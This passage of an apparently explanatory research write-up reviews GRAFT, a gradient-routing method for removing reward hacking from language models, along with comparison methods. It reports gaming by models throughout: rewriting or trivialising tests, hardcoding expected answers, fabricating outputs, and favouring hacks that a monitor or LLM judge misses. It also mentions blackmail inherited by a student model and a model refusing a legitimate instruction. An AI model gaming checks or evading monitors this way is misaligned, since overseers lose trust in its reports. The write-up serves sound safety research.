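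The result for inoculation prompting is harder to interpret, because Khalifa and colleagues got a much better one with the same model and puzzles. They told the model in the training prompt that the environment had a loophole and how to override the test. Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly every attempt during training, but when they removed the instruction, the model almost stopped hacking. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, however, the method lowered the true solve rate early in training, and the rate only partly recovered.

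Ward and colleagues tried seven inoculation prompts and one unrelated control, an instruction about code formatting. The prompts varied in whether they ordered the model to rewrite the test or merely permitted it, and in whether they named the hack or said only that passing the test mattered. They reported the strongest prompt, but they used the learning rate from the runs with no intervention instead of tuning it for this method. The wording or the training settings may explain why their version of inoculation prompting left more hacking behind, so the gap between GRAFT and inoculation prompting is less certain than the gap between GRAFT and its unrouted version.

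### Which model a developer would choose

A developer with this monitor would not know the true hacking rates. To see which model such a developer would release, Ward and colleagues ranked the trained models by a score that uses only visible information:

$$\text{score} = \text{reward} - 2 \times \text{detectable hack rate}$$

Apart from GRAFT, the best performer was a model trained with the reward penalty. It hacked in 28% of attempts, and the monitor flagged none of its constraint removals.

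Such a model can score higher than an honest one because undetected hacks count as solved puzzles. Suppose an honest model solves 70% of the puzzles and fails the rest, while a penalized model solves 60% and cheats undetectably on another 28%. If each pass earns 1 point, the honest model averages 0.70 points per puzzle and the penalized one 0.88. A larger weight on detectable hacks would not change either score, since neither model produces any.

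Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the general danger in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as a monitor that is useful early in training but later fails to detect hacks. In this experiment, the model's hacks changed during training while the monitor stayed fixed.

The ranking does not show that a developer would choose GRAFT. Ward and colleagues excluded the GRAFT models when they named the winner, and a penalized model could outscore an honest GRAFT model for the same reason it outscores other honest models. To choose GRAFT, a developer would have to prefer it for how it works or run a separate check for hacks the monitor misses.

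### Leaving out the anchor updates

GRAFT's anchor updates, which train the model with only the RETAIN adapter on, were unnecessary on these puzzles. The table below gives averages with standard errors.

| Version | Runs | Task performance | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primed model | none | 60.2% | 4.7% |
| GRAFT | 8 | 79.2% ± 1.0 | 1.6% ± 0.4 |
| GRAFT without anchor updates | 3 | 77.8% ± 0.5 | 0.4% ± 0.4 |

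Ward and colleagues found no significant benefit from the anchor updates, and hacking was, if anything, slightly lower without them. This is encouraging for developers who have no loophole-free environment to train in. It also means the LeetCode problems probably don't explain GRAFT's low hack rate. But the runs lasted only 200 steps, and the researchers suspect that the model would stop producing coherent text in its deployment configuration if trained much longer without anchors.

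### When only half the puzzles allow cheating

In the main experiment, the model could cheat on every puzzle. Ward and colleagues also ran a version in which it could cheat on only half of them. For the other half, they told the model in the prompt that only the expression counted, that the numbers and target would come from the original puzzle, and that the environment would ignore changes to the test.

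The baselines did better in this version. All the methods reached roughly the same solve rate in the clean environment, probably because a model could cheat on only half of the puzzles and still had to do arithmetic on the rest. Inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both solve rate and hacking, but GRAFT still beat the other baselines.

The half-and-half version provides the most important qualification to the main result. Real training usually mixes many tasks, and they probably don't all have an easy loophole, so this version is more realistic in that respect. In it, inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence to the prompt, worked as well as GRAFT, which uses two adapters and a modified optimizer. Inoculation prompting also doesn't need a monitor during training, although the researchers used theirs beforehand to find candidate prompts.

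The half-and-half version is artificial in another way, however, because its prompt tells the model which puzzles it cannot cheat on, and real tasks seldom have such labels. Inoculation prompting also still requires knowing roughly what behavior to ask for.

### Carrying the hacking to new tasks

If the FORGET adapter had learned only how to rewrite one particular test, deleting the adapter would prevent little other reward hacking. Ward and colleagues therefore tested the models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval (a standard collection of short Python exercises) and LeetCode. Both sets used the same two-file format as the puzzles, with tests that the model could edit.

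In the table below, HumanEval performance is the share of solutions that pass every test, and LeetCode performance is the average share of hidden tests passed. For methods other than GRAFT, each hack rate is the sum of the rates the paper lists for each kind of hack, so it may be slightly off due to rounding.

| Model | HumanEval hacks | HumanEval performance | LeetCode hacks | LeetCode performance |
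|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primed model | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, FORGET adapter deleted | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |
| GRAFT without routing | 3.0% | 72.5% | 24.5% | 29.0% |
| No intervention | 29.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| Reward penalty | 7.4% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 61.1% | 24.8% | 26.3% |
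| Preventative steering | 18.0% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 19.0% |
| Anchor environment only | 0.7% | 75.1% | 8.8% | 46.4% |

With both adapters on, the GRAFT model hacked far more often than the primed model in both environments, and deleting the FORGET adapter brought hacking back to about the original level. On HumanEval, the GRAFT model mostly hacked by replacing the tests with trivial ones, as it had on the puzzles. On LeetCode, it mostly hacked by hardcoding the expected answers to the visible tests, which it did in 30.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the primed model.

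The LeetCode result is more interesting because the model could not have learned that hack from the puzzles. A puzzle has a single answer and no hidden tests, so there is nothing to gain by memorizing the visible tests. The FORGET adapter had apparently learned something more general than how to rewrite a test. But the size of the effect varied greatly across the eight runs, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points on LeetCode and 7.7 on HumanEval, where the average was only 8.7%.

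Hacking had also spread between tasks in *Countdown-Code*, which had no adapter to delete. According to a language-model judge, after priming alone Qwen3-8B exploited the visible tests in about 3% of the HumanEval solutions that passed them, and after reinforcement learning on the puzzles it did so in 17%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a penalty based on the complete file comparison reduced this spread from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

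The penalty with a blind spot also reduced hacking, but mainly the hack it covered. In both environments, the penalized model hacked less than the model trained with no intervention, but more than three times as often as the primed model. On LeetCode, most of the reduction came from fewer trivial tests, which the penalized model wrote in 0.4% of attempts, compared with 19.2% with no intervention. It typed in the expected answers in 28.8% of attempts, almost as often as with no intervention (31.2%), and replaced the tests with other, nontrivial ones in 9.6%. It was still more likely than the primed model to use hacks the penalty didn't cover.

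Training on the anchor environment alone beat GRAFT on every measure in the table. This is unsurprising on LeetCode, since that model was trained only on LeetCode problems and the evaluation may include some of the same ones. But it also solved more HumanEval problems, 75.1% compared with 68.9%, and HumanEval was new to both models. A developer who mainly wants a better programmer and has a loophole-free set of programming problems is better off training on those alone. GRAFT is useful for teaching a model a task that has no such set, as with the puzzles, where training on LeetCode alone helped only slightly.

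The shared file format also matters. Ward and colleagues tried five variants of the prompts that looked less like the puzzles. In one, the model could see the LeetCode tests but not edit them. With both adapters on, it typed in the expected answers in 40.6% of attempts, compared with 12.3% for the primed model. In the other four, the hack rate with both adapters on stayed within about 2 points of the primed model's, so there was almost no extra hacking to remove. Deleting the FORGET adapter in those four made the model 3 to 7 points worse at the task, so some of what the adapter had learned was evidently useful for honest programming.

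## A 32-billion-parameter model learning from recorded coding sessions

Ward and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate recordings of stronger models working on programming and system administration tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks. The model received no reward and attempted no tasks itself until training was over, so it could not shift its training data toward hacks the monitor missed. The risk was that it would copy hacks the developers had failed to find.

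This kind of imitation, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), may strongly affect how a model behaves. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant traits of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with SFT, not from reinforcement learning. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

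### Terminal Wrench

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) contains 331 tasks that an agent can pass without doing the work. In each task, the agent controls a computer by typing commands into a terminal, reading the output and deciding what to type next. It might have to write a script, configure a service or train a machine learning model. Tests written for that task then check the result.

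The researchers started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. They told the agent to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended, and ran more than 40,000 attempts. A language-model judge found at least one hack in each of 395 tasks. After further attempts and some checking by hand, 331 tasks remained, about 18% of the original set.

The final dataset contains 3,632 hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It also has 2,352 honest solutions that the same models produced without the instruction. In 2,243 of the hacks, the agent wrote something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071 it fabricated the expected output, and in 428 it replaced or altered system programs or standard code libraries (a hack can belong to several categories). Most of the loopholes the agents used are specific to one task, so a benchmark's maintainers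 can't close them all with a single patch.

### A training set that is half hacks

Ward and colleagues used 232 of the tasks for training and held back the other 99 for testing. They took the honest solutions and an equal number of hacks from the training tasks, leaving out recordings longer than 16,384 tokens. They deleted the instruction to hack from the prompts, so the agents in the training data appear to cheat in response to an ordinary request.

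They then labeled a random 20% of the hacks. Out of every 100 recordings, 50 were therefore honest, 10 were labeled hacks and 40 were unlabeled hacks. The share of hacks among the unlabeled recordings was

$$\frac{40}{50 + 40} \approx 44\%$$

If the recordings are spread evenly across tasks, the training set had roughly 3,000 of them, including about 300 labeled hacks. This setup represents a developer who can identify a few hacks with confidence, perhaps because people review a small sample, and knows nothing about the rest. It also assumes that the developer never labels an honest session as a hack. With GRAFT, only the FORGET adapter would learn from a mislabeled session, so the developer would later delete anything useful it learned.

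By the same estimate, fewer than 30 of the unlabeled recordings served as anchors. Since about 44% of the unlabeled recordings contained hacks, the RETAIN adapter was sometimes trained on hacks with the FORGET adapter switched off. The researchers consider this acceptable because copying a hack does not add more hacks to a fixed training set.

They compared GRAFT with seven other ways of using the same recordings, and with Qwen3-32B before any of this training.

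| Method | Labeled hacks | Other recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Imitate | Imitate |
| Monitor filtering | Remove | Imitate |
| Oracle filtering | Remove | Remove the hacks, imitate the rest |
| Gradient ascent | Train the model away from them | Imitate |
| Inoculation prompting | Imitate, with a request to hack in the prompt | Same |
| Inoculation adapter | Train the FORGET adapter first, then freeze it | Train the RETAIN adapter |
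| GRAFT without routing | Update both adapters, delete one at the end | Same |
| GRAFT | Update the FORGET adapter | Update both adapters, delete FORGET at the end |

Oracle filtering is an ideal that no real developer could reach, since it requires a monitor that never makes a mistake. The researchers tried two texts for inoculation prompting. One was a short paraphrase of the instruction Bercovich and colleagues had used to elicit the hacks, and the other came from the reward hacking experiments by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They added the text to every recording, including the honest ones, so this method did not use the labels.

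### Results with ordinary prompts

Each trained model attempted the 99 held-out tasks, with up to 64 turns and an hour per task. The task's own tests determined whether the solution passed. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, then scored the session from 0 to 1 for reward hacking. A score of 0.8 or more counted as a hack, even if the tests failed. A solution counted as correct only if it passed the tests and the session scored below 0.8.

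With ordinary prompts, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks under every method except no intervention and monitor filtering. GRAFT's rate was among the lowest, but these rates were too low for the test to distinguish it well from the other methods. The model was already below 5% before training, so most methods could stay there just by keeping training from increasing the hacking.

Monitor filtering had little chance of doing well because it removed only a fifth of the hacks, which reduced their share of the training data from 50% to 44%. It is a realistic baseline for a developer who finds few hacks, but a weak test of filtering in general.

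GRAFT without routing also stayed below 5%, and it solved more tasks than GRAFT. Its training was essentially the same as with no intervention, except that an adapter was deleted at the end. Neither adapter had a special role, so the researchers averaged the results of deleting each one. Based on these figures alone, a developer would have no reason to use routing.

### Asking the models to hack

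The researchers then repeated the test with the hack-eliciting prompt from *Terminal Wrench* added to each task. The prompt describes the agent as an authorized tester working in an isolated sandbox. It instructs the agent to look for weaknesses in the checks and, where possible, exploit them instead of solving the task in the intended way. If the agent finds no shortcut, it should stop and report that.

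A developer can use such a prompt to look for a tendency that ordinary prompts seldom bring out. It produced much larger differences.

| Model | Tasks with hacking when asked to hack |
|---|---|
| GRAFT | 0 of 99 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | about 30% |
| Oracle filtering | about 30% |
| GRAFT without routing | about 80% |

The unrouted model had evidently learned a lot of hacking, though it rarely hacked under ordinary prompts. Deleting one of its adapters did not remove what it had learned. A model with the same architecture, trained on the same recordings but with routing, never hacked in this test, so Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to routing.

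The comparison with oracle filtering is more surprising. The oracle-filtered model, which trained only on honest sessions, hacked on request about as often as the original model. The GRAFT model trained on many hacks, yet it hacked less than the original. GRAFT therefore kept new hacking out of the RETAIN adapter and also reduced the original model's existing tendency to hack when asked. This reduction may have occurred because the RETAIN adapter learned to counteract the FORGET adapter during honest sessions.

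With this prompt, GRAFT and oracle filtering produced correct solutions at about the same rate, which is a good result for GRAFT because it had labels for only a fifth of the hacks. The oracle-filtered model hacked on about 30% of tasks, while the GRAFT model, by the researchers' reading of its sessions, attempted an honest solution every time. Yet the extra honest attempts apparently didn't lead to more solved tasks. Perhaps the oracle-filtered model mostly hacked on tasks neither model could solve, or perhaps the GRAFT model was slightly worse at solving the tasks.

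GRAFT also outperformed the inoculation adapter, which learned from the same labeled hacks but, unlike the FORGET adapter, could not later learn from the unlabeled ones.

This is not a fair test of inoculation prompting. The method is supposed to produce a model that hacks when asked and behaves well otherwise, and one of the two training texts paraphrased the prompt used in the test. Even if the method had worked perfectly, the model could still hack on most tasks here.

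### What zero out of 99 means

A result of 0 out of 99 does not establish that the model's true hacking rate is zero. The researchers used Wilson intervals for tests with one attempt per task, as this one had. When a test finds no hacks in $n$ attempts, the upper end of the interval is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{1.645^2}{99 + 1.645^2} \approx 2.7\%$$

where $z = 1.645$ gives a 90% interval. For a model that hacks on 30% of the tasks, the same method gives a range of about 23% to 38%. The gap between GRAFT and the untrained model is therefore much too large to come from the choice of tasks or from luck in individual attempts.

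The researchers trained each method only once, so the interval doesn't capture how much the result would vary between training runs. In the arithmetic experiment, hacking by the finished GRAFT models varied little across eight runs, which is mildly reassuring. But that experiment used a smaller model and a much simpler task, and a second run here could plausibly produce a few hacks.

The measurement also depends on a language-model judge. Bercovich and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4, a larger model than the judge in this experiment, recognized the hacks in their dataset. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest sessions. GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's full reasoning. It caught 62% after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove open references to hacking, and 44% when it could see only the commands and their output.

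A judge could therefore miss many hacks in these tasks. But missed hacks are unlikely to explain the zero result, because the same judge found hacking in about 80% of the unrouted model's sessions. Ward and colleagues also examined GRAFT sessions by hand and found no attempts to hack. An exact count would be better evidence, and Efroni's benchmark of 89 terminal tasks with planted loopholes could provide one, though only for hacks that use those loopholes.

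#### Random labels are an easy case

The random choice of labels limits the result more than the size of the test does. With about 300 labeled hacks drawn at random, the FORGET adapter would be trained on around 185 solutions with no real logic, 88 fabricated outputs and 35 altered system programs. So every common type of hack in the unlabeled data would also appear among the labels.

A real monitor would miss some types of hacks much more often than others. When Bercovich and colleagues rewrote the agents' reasoning, detection fell most for hacks that looked like legitimate work, such as using a trivially simple method that happened to pass, or following the instructions literally while violating their intent. A developer relying on that judge would have few labels for these hacks, and the FORGET adapter might learn little about them. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that realistic labeling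 errors depend on the content of a session, but they did not test GRAFT with such errors on these recordings.

#### The same prompt produced the training data

The test used a single hack-eliciting prompt, the same one that had elicited every hack in the training set. Ward and colleagues removed it from the training prompts but don't mention rewriting the agents' own messages, which may still have referred to it. According to the dataset's documentation, quoted in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), the reasoning in the original hack recordings still contains such references. Bercovich and colleagues also released versions of the recordings with rewritten messages.

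If the references remained, the labeled and unlabeled hacks shared an obvious marker that honest sessions lacked. The FORGET adapter could have learned to respond to language about testing for exploits, in which case the finished model's resistance might be limited to prompts like this one. A useful further test would use a differently worded request, or a strong incentive to hack without any request.

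#### Refusing an instruction

Ward and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't hack when told to is failing to follow the user's instructions, which may be undesirable. The prompt describes legitimate work, since companies need to know whether their tests have loopholes, and *Terminal Wrench* exists because models followed this prompt. Under the prompt's rules, an agent that can't find a shortcut should report that, and solving the task the intended way counts as a failure. The GRAFT model always tried to solve the task the intended way.

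Most developers would presumably prefer a model that never cheats on its own but can still look for loopholes when a tester asks. This experiment gives no evidence that GRAFT produces such a model. Ward and colleagues present the zero only as evidence that the method can effectively reduce a tendency. It is also unclear whether the GRAFT model lost the skill of finding exploits or only the inclination to use it. Briefly retraining the model on hacks, as Shilov, Cloud and colleagues did with biology knowledge, would help distinguish the two.

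### Why filtering often leaves a behavior behind

Filtering can fail even when a developer removes every recording that clearly shows the unwanted behavior. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how traits pass from a teacher model to a student that imitates it. The student was a pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash, and the training set had 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model.

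The team kept the prompts fixed and changed which models answered them. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student doubted that the year was 2026 and used blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when the team instead used the answers from Olmo's training data, which other models had written.

The team then looked for the prompts responsible. In 734 cases an answer mentioned a date, and in 540 an answer involved roleplay. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's removed the doubts about the year, and doing the same for the roleplay prompts removed the blackmail. But dropping those prompts while keeping Gemini's other answers had almost no effect.

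The team suggests that related behavior in the remaining answers makes up for the examples that were removed, but it does not know whether this comes from milder examples of the trait or from the student inferring a whole personality from the data. The results are preliminary, but *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) describes the same pattern in work by Conmy, where negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another even after he filtered out the documents that obviously displayed them.

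Oracle filtering did not fail in this way on *Terminal Wrench*. The model trained on the filtered data hacked no more than the untrained model when asked to hack, and it rarely hacked otherwise. One likely reason is that removing the hacks still left honest solutions to the same kinds of tasks, an average of about seven per task in the full dataset. The model therefore had examples of what to do in those situations, as the Gemini student did when the team replaced answers instead of dropping them.

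The origin of the hacks may also matter. The teacher models cheated because a prompt told them to, and their honest sessions came from separate runs without that prompt, so those sessions may contain little trace of a tendency to cheat. A teacher that cheats without being told to could pass on the tendency through sessions that contain no recognizable hack and so would not be labeled as hacks. Under GRAFT, these sessions would update both adapters, and nobody has tested whether the FORGET adapter would absorb enough of the tendency to protect the finished model.

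## Why undetected cheating disappears too, and how far the result may carry

In the GRAFT experiments, undetected hacks updated the RETAIN adapter along with honest work, yet the finished models rarely hacked. Ward and colleagues propose three explanations, which they call preempting exploration, inoculation and absorption. Each one reduces a different factor in a rough formula for how much hacking the RETAIN adapter learns:

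$$\text{hacking learned} \approx \sum_t n_t\,u_t\,c_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of undetected hacks at training step $t$, $u_t$ is the size of the update each one causes, and $c_t$ is the share of that update that goes to the RETAIN adapter. Preempting exploration lowers $n_t$, inoculation lowers $u_t$, and absorption lowers $c_t$.

All three could be at work at once, but the experiments test them differently. With both adapters on, undetected hacks stayed rare on the arithmetic puzzles but common in some of the six small environments, where the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2 did simple tasks such as naming the color of a banana. In the coding sessions, the number of undetected hacks was fixed because the model was imitating recordings.

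### Preempting exploration

A model that already earns full reward from detected hacks has little to gain from other hacks. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives a rough measure of this. For a behavior that each attempt either shows or doesn't show, it says

$$\text{change in frequency} \propto p\,(r - \bar{r})$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that show the behavior, $r$ is their average reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of all attempts. In a simplified training setup, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the equation tracked such changes very well. It also implies that a behavior no attempt shows cannot spread, however much reward it would earn.

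Suppose constraint removal always earns 1 point on the arithmetic puzzles and the average attempt earns 0.6, a difference of 0.4. Once trivial tests raise the average to 0.95, the difference falls to 0.05, and constraint removal spreads only an eighth as fast. A penalty on trivial tests prevents them from raising the average, so constraint removal keeps its advantage.

GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the mean, so the advantage it calculates for an undetected hack doesn't shrink in this way. The two kinds of hack still compete for probability, because flagged hacks get the same advantage as undetected ones and the probabilities of all attempts must add up to 1. Preempting exploration therefore makes undetected hacks rarer during training, but it doesn't shrink the RETAIN adapter's update from each one.

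The arithmetic experiment fits this explanation, since undetectable hacks never became more common during training. But that result doesn't follow from the Price equation alone. Trivial tests started at 2.0% of attempts and constraint removal at 1.6%. If both always earned full reward, they would have grown in proportion, and constraint removal would have reached about 30% by the time trivial tests reached 38%. Trivial tests must have had some other advantage. They may have passed more reliably, or training may have amplified their small initial lead.

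Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying it to the puzzles might show why one hack crowded out the others, which would help predict whether the same thing would happen with another monitor.

Preempting exploration cannot explain the results on recorded coding sessions, where the model does no exploring, or in the small environments where the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training.

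### Inoculation

If the FORGET adapter already makes an undetected hack likely, training on that hack changes the RETAIN adapter less. The push from each example is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is now the probability the model gives to the hack with both adapters on.

This works best with fixed recordings. In reinforcement learning, a more likely hack also turns up more often in the training data. If the model faces a single choice between hacking and working honestly, and the advantage of hacking stays the same, the combined push from all the hacks is proportional to

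$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0.05 when the model hacks 5% of the time, 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. A half-trained FORGET adapter could therefore expose the RETAIN adapter to more hacking than having no FORGET adapter would. The protection becomes strong only when the model hacks almost every time it can.

Inoculation explains the results in the small environments better than those in the puzzles, because undetected hacks were common in some of the small environments while both adapters were on and rare after the deletion. The timing is harder to explain, because in some of these environments the deployed model's hacking fell only after the reward had leveled off. An early period of exposure would explain why the deployed model had learned to hack, but all three mechanisms only slow the RETAIN adapter's learning and would not make it unlearn a hack. The penalties on anchor attempts may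 have done that, although Ward and colleagues do not test this.

In the coding experiment, which is a more direct comparison, GRAFT did better than the frozen inoculation adapter. Ward and colleagues conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's results. Inoculation by an adapter that keeps improving could still fully explain them. GRAFT's FORGET adapter also trains on the unlabeled hacks, so it gets better at predicting them and leaves less for the RETAIN adapter to learn.

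### Absorption

In their original work on gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues proposed an effect called absorption. If the FORGET adapter already contains features related to hacking, an undetected hack may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the RETAIN adapter.

Absorption would explain why routing matters so much. Without routing, nothing makes one adapter learn to hack before the other, and deleting one left far more hacking behind, both on the puzzles and on the coding tasks when the prompt asked for hacks. But inoculation also predicts that more hacking would remain without routing, so these comparisons can't distinguish between the two explanations.

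Ward and colleagues looked for absorption more directly by measuring gradient norms, the overall sizes of the updates. In exploratory experiments in small environments, they did not reproduce the clear separation that Shilov and colleagues saw in the removable parameters for Spanish. They did not publish the details, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

The missing separation counts against a simple version of absorption, in which undetected hacks barely change the RETAIN adapter. It does not rule out a version in which the adapter changes in ways that have little effect once it works alone. Suppose training updates the adapters on an undetected hack $h$ with advantage $\hat{a}$. After a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of a similar hack $h'$ in the deployed model changes by about

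$$\eta\,\hat{a}\;\nabla_{\theta_R}\log \pi_{R+F}(h)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_R}\log \pi_R(h')$$

The two gradients describe how the RETAIN adapter's parameters affect the hack, one with both adapters on and the other with the FORGET adapter off. Their dot product can be close to zero even when both gradients are large, if they point in unrelated directions. Tracking the dot product during training would test absorption better than comparing the gradients' sizes, because it measures what reaches the deployed model.

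### What flagged hacks need to have in common with the others

If a model learns an undetected hack that has nothing in common with the flagged ones, what the FORGET adapter has learned from the flagged hacks is irrelevant. The two adapters are the same size, started out the same way and both learn from unflagged attempts, so each should learn about half of the new hack. Deleting the FORGET adapter would leave the other half in the model, as in GRAFT without routing.

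Inoculation and absorption therefore both require that what the FORGET adapter learns from detected hacks extends to undetected ones. Preempting exploration requires only that a detectable hack earns about as much reward as an undetectable one on the same prompts. GRPO only compares attempts at the same prompt, so a high-reward detectable hack on one set of tasks gives no protection on tasks where only undetectable hacks are possible.

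Ward and colleagues tested this in three of the small environments by swapping the hacks the monitor could detect with those it couldn't. In two of them, which ask questions about cities and household objects, the GRAFT model's hacking still fell to about zero. In the third, called addition, the model hacked at a rate of about 60%. There, the model adds three-digit numbers and, on some problems, earns a bonus for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor normally flags hacks that contain "indeed", and after the swap it flags only those that don't.

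Ward and colleagues attribute the two successes to the fact that a substantial fraction of the hacks remained detectable. The starting rates do not fully support this as a general rule:

| Environment and monitor | Detectable share of hacks before training | Result with GRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, original monitor | 81% | Little or no hacking |
| Addition, swapped monitor | 19% | Hack rate of about 60% |
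| Banana questions, original monitor | 20% | Little or no hacking |

The banana environment started with almost the same detectable share as the swapped addition environment. The difference between them may come from which hacks earned the most. In both environments, an answer needs three of the four words to earn the full bonus, and fewer words earn less. In the banana environment, any three words include at least two that the monitor flags, so every hack that earns the full bonus is detectable. In the swapped addition environment, three of the four possible three-word combinations include "indeed" and escape detection. If so, a developer would need to know whether the monitor catches the hacks that training will eventually favor, which is much harder to measure in advance than how many it catches at the start.

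Random misses did less damage. When Ward and colleagues made the monitor flag only a random tenth of the detectable hacks, GRAFT often still reduced hacking significantly. It allowed less hacking than the reward penalty at every detection rate they tried, although it often taught the task less well. Which hacks the monitor flags can apparently matter more than how many it flags.

The evidence from the 8-billion-parameter model is mixed. Its FORGET adapter generalized to a new kind of hack on LeetCode problems but added almost no hacking under most of the less familiar prompts, so the hacking behavior it learned was still partly tied to the training format.

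### Obstacles to use in frontier training

Hu and colleagues say their experiments were limited to small models and simple monitors. The monitors in reinforcement learning were fixed rules, whereas a commercial developer would probably use a language model as a judge. In principle, GRAFT has an advantage with such a judge, because an attempt that fools it gets no more reward than one that doesn't. With both adapters on, the models in the small environments never learned which hacks were detectable. Models might likewise not learn which hacks a judge can detect, even if they could otherwise learn to deceive or impersonate it.

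But judges also flag honest work, as one often did in *Steering RL Training*, and the GRAFT experiments varied only how many hacks the monitor missed. Unlike a penalty, GRAFT would not discourage wrongly flagged work, but the deployed model would still not learn from it. If the judge regularly mistook unusual but valid solutions for hacks, the RETAIN adapter would learn mainly the conventional ones.

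#### Longer tasks and larger models

The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and each attempt was a single response. The 32-billion-parameter model learned from long sessions, but only by imitation and in one training run. Roland and colleagues' removable knowledge modules separated better in larger models, which gives some reason to hope the result will hold at larger sizes, but those models weren't trained with reinforcement learning.

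The length of attempts may be a bigger problem than size. GRAFT routes an entire attempt according to one flag. If an agent works honestly for 100 turns and then edits a test, the RETAIN adapter learns nothing, even from the honest turns. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, developers could in principle route only the part that contains the hack. Cloud and colleagues routed individual words.

This would need much more detailed labels. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, produced such labels for 103 coding sessions of up to 120 turns. A language model marked roughly sentence-length segments as hacking or not, with an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, where 1 is perfect. Even with accurate labels, it would be unclear how to treat the honest turns before a hack, because their reward comes from the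 hack.

#### Finding a safe place to practice

Training on the puzzles for 200 steps did not require anchor updates. In the small environments, leaving them out reduced task performance to near zero in two cases and below the untrained model in a third. A long commercial training run would probably need anchors too.

Tasks without loopholes may be hard to find, but Ward and colleagues also got good results with anchors that allowed some hacking. In another test in the small environments, which used anchor prompts where hacking earned nothing, the GRAFT models did not hack even with 16 target attempts for every anchor attempt. Penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six environments even when half of all attempts were anchors. The researchers caution that the anchors may account for the improvement at the task in this test, so it mainly shows that training can include a great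 deal of hacking without the model retaining the behavior.

Filtering the anchor data may not be enough when a model learns from recordings. Google DeepMind found that traits can persist even after the examples that clearly show them are removed. Easier tasks that developers can check completely are a more promising source of anchor data, but nobody has tested how much practice on easy tasks helps a RETAIN adapter with hard ones.

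#### Losing useful skills

Honest work updates both adapters, so some of what the model learns from it ends up in the FORGET adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed. Ward and colleagues give this as one possible reason GRAFT often does worse at the task than a penalty. Anchor updates help because they train the RETAIN adapter to do the task on its own.

In discussing the removable knowledge modules, Anthropic notes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Reward hacking raises a similar difficulty, because a programmer who understands exactly what a test checks can use that understanding to write correct code or to get around the test. GRAFT would ideally delete the inclination to cheat and leave the understanding, but no step in its training procedure distinguishes the two.

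GRAFT can also fail because the model hacks too much. In one small environment, the model is asked to sort lists of numbers but can earn reward by copying the list unsorted. Copying normally works only on some prompts, and an instruction about the output format marks the others. When Ward and colleagues replaced that instruction with a much subtler cue, the model tried copying on every prompt. It never produced a sorted list, so training had no correct answers to reinforce in either adapter. Penalties did slightly better because they made sorting worthwhile on more of the prompts.

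### When to penalize and when to route

Ward and colleagues suggest weighing the risk of a policy that exploits the monitor against the benefit of more effective learning. The case for a penalty is strongest when a check catches a known hack nearly every time and the hack has no easy substitute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports penalties in this situation. The language model's developers predicted how a behavior would change during reinforcement learning from how common it was beforehand and how much reward it earned. They found that changes to the reward accurately predicted how far misbehavior would fall.

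Routing makes more sense when the monitor catches some examples of a broader kind of cheating and the model could easily switch to others. It is a poor choice if the model would otherwise hack on nearly every attempt, as in the sorting environment, because training can't reinforce honest behavior until it appears.

Developers can also combine penalties with routing by using some monitors for each. If they have just one monitor, they can penalize flagged hacks only in anchor attempts, as Ward and colleagues did in the small environments.

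Penalizing flagged attempts and also routing them would be less sensible. The penalty would make those hacks rare, so the FORGET adapter would have few examples to learn from. It would also restore the advantage of switching to undetected hacks. It is safer to penalize a family of hacks that has a reliable check, and to leave the reward unchanged for families that the monitor covers only partly.

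One option for a developer without a useful monitor is the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, which needs no flags and does not change the reward. It adds a term to the loss that keeps the model's predictions on the prompt close to those of a reference model, while leaving its answers free to change. Hack rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was as good or better. GRAFT and this method have not been compared on the same tasks. Such a comparison would be valuable because this method is simpler and doesn't depend on what a monitor catches.

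### Where the flags could come from

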